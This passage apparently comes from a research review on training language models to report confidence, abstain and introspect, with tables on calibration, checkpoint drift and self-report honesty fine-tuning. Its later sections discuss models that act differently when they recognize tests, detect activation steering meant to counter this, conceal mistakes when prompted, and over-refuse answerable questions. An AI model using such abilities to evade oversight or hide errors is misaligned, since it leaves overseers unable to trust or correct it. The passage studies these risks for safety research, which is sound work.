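| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Using CalibSFT before RLCR improved every measure, and accuracy rose by almost two points on both groups of tests. CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC with each of four other confidence-training methods. On its own, though, it lowered the model's overall confidence outside math but made that confidence less informative about which answers were right, a problem that ECE alone would not have shown.

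Even the combined method left ECE twice as high outside math as on math. Broadening the model's range of confidence before RL seems to help it learn from the reward, but doesn't replace calibration data from the subjects people will use the model for.

### Calibration that goes out of date

A model's confidence can also become wrong because its knowledge changes. A model that learns a new fact should become more confident about it, even if nobody repeats the calibration training. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this on pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Marin 8B, another open model. They trained small add-ons to state a confidence for early checkpoints, then used the same add-ons on later ones.

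Ordinary scores make old calibration look better than it is, because most questions that one checkpoint gets right are also easy for the next. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. These are the AUROC values on trivia questions for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo:

| Source of confidence | All questions | Questions where correctness changed |
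|---|---|---|
| Old confidence, reused unchanged | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Add-on trained on early checkpoints | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Probability of the model's own answer | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| Add-on trained on the later checkpoints | 0.898 | 0.827 |

Reusing old confidence scores seems to work reasonably well across all questions, but it does no better than chance on the questions that changed. The add-on from early checkpoints did better than chance, but a rule that always trusts the later checkpoint would have scored 0.712. Confidence based on the model's answer probabilities tracked the changes much better without any training, probably because those probabilities change along with the model's knowledge.

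Training one add-on on several early checkpoints raised Marin's AUROC on changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806. It raised the larger Olmo's score by only 0.015 and didn't improve the smaller Olmo's.

Most post-training changes a model's knowledge far less than the bulk of pretraining does, so these numbers probably overstate the problem for a developer who adds another round of math or dialogue data. The test is still useful after post-training, because the developer can collect the questions where the model's answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong and check whether its confidence rose or fell to match.

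### Whose errors should a model confess?

Another question is where the errors in honesty training data should come from. In self-report fine-tuning, a model answers factual questions, giving a wrong answer half the time, and then learns to say truthfully whether it lied. Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared two versions on GPT-4.1, using the same questions, format and number of examples. One version used wrong answers that the model never gives, and the other used mistakes it had made.

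Honesty learned from supplied errors carried over much better than honesty learned from the model's own errors. In one test, researchers prompted the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was truthful. The model trained on supplied errors confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it falsely confessed to right ones. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, about the same as without training. The gap was wider in a test where the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, such as getting the user's email address.

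But training on supplied errors also taught the model to give wrong answers. The model trained this way was wrong on 48% of the factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own errors. The post gives the original model's error rate as "essentially 0%" in one place and 9% in another, so the harm from training a model on its own errors may have been small or negligible.

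Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty, and the results supported neither. It made almost no difference how strongly the model believed its own mistakes. The model trained on its own mistakes also hadn't learned to reject only those, since both models rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time. These results come from one model and mostly one random seed.

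They conclude that the version with supplied errors is suitable only for auditing. A developer could train a copy of a model this way, question the copy about hidden goals and never release it. If the copy reported a hidden goal, the developer would still need to check the original model for it, because the training might also have changed the copy's behavior.

### How much self-monitoring should developers want?

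The best argument for more self-monitoring is practical. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that outputs "I don't know" when evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, so that a clinician reviews the case. A model that can detect when it is likely to fail can also ask for clarification, look something up or spend more effort on a problem. Developers can check these abilities against whether the model's answers were right.

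Accurate reports of internal states could also be useful. Macar and colleagues suggest that they could help with debugging and let safety researchers ask a model about its state instead of reverse-engineering it. So far, outside tools often detect these states better than the model's own reports do. In Ferrara's experiments, a linear probe detected the pain state that the models failed to report, and at the highest dose an unaltered model recognized pain in 15% to 79% of the altered answers just by reading them.

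Training can produce convincing reports that aren't faithful, which is the main reason for caution. A model can learn to say "I notice something unusual" as a stock phrase, and the false positives after emotive training show how easily this happens. The best protection is to vary the internal state while keeping the text the same, and to test the model on states that weren't in the training data. Introspection fine-tuning and Ferrara's labeled examples both did the first, and Ferrara's tests on new states showed why the second is also needed. Researchers can only run such tests on states they know how to produce, so a model that passes could still be unreliable about others.

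Self-monitoring might also help a model evade oversight. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that researchers have proposed steering activations to counter this. A model that notices the steering could recognize the test anyway. Macar and colleagues report that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models that detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false positives. The training also weakened the models' refusals.

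One reply is that avoiding such training doesn't stop models from detecting steering. The Qwen model in the Pearson-Vogel experiments had not been trained to detect it, yet changing the prompt was enough to bring out the ability. This is a good reason to test for the ability but only a weak one to strengthen it. A better reply is that developers can choose which kind of self-knowledge to train. Abstention and calibrated confidence don't require a model to detect changes to its activations, and the abilities measured so far transfer poorly even between similar tasks. Developers can therefore pursue most of the practical benefits without deliberately teaching a model to notice oversight.

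Training a model to deny all internal states isn't a safe default either. Without the adapter, Qwen2.5-32B denied any change in all 17,640 reports, although the pain direction clearly altered its choices. Because the denials never varied, they provide no evidence about the model's state. Macar and colleagues recommend treating self-reports in safety-critical settings as an extra signal, not an authority, which seems right for both affirmations and denials.

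The table matches each aim a developer might have with the data that has come closest to achieving it:

| Developer's aim | Data change | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report changed activations more often | Preference pairs that affirm a functional counterpart of internal states | Better detection in all five models | The model makes claims about itself that nobody has verified |
| Locate a change in activations | SFT on sentence numbers that follow the injection | 9.6% to 60.6% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama | The skill may not extend to natural states |
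| Name a particular state | Labeled examples with identical text and different activations | 100% on held-out tasks | The model gives new states the wrong name |
| Stop claims of feelings | Preference pairs that favor denial | Indirect: counteracting denial improved detection | Real changes go unreported |
| Decline unanswerable questions | Unanswerable problems as a tenth of the RL data | Large rise in refusals in three of four models | The model refuses questions it could answer |
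| Keep abstaining after math RL | CPT before SFT and RL | F1 of 66.4 against 60.8 at 14 billion parameters | Extra math SFT may do as well in small models |
| State more accurate confidence | CalibSFT before RLCR | ECE of 0.086 against 0.145 on math | Confidence remains less reliable outside math |
| Keep confidence up to date | Confidence training on several checkpoints | Large gain in Marin 8B, little or none in two Olmo models | Good overall scores hide outdated confidence |
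| Make an audited copy confess | SFT on supplied errors | A 48-point gap between true and false confessions, against 5 | The copy gives many more wrong answers |
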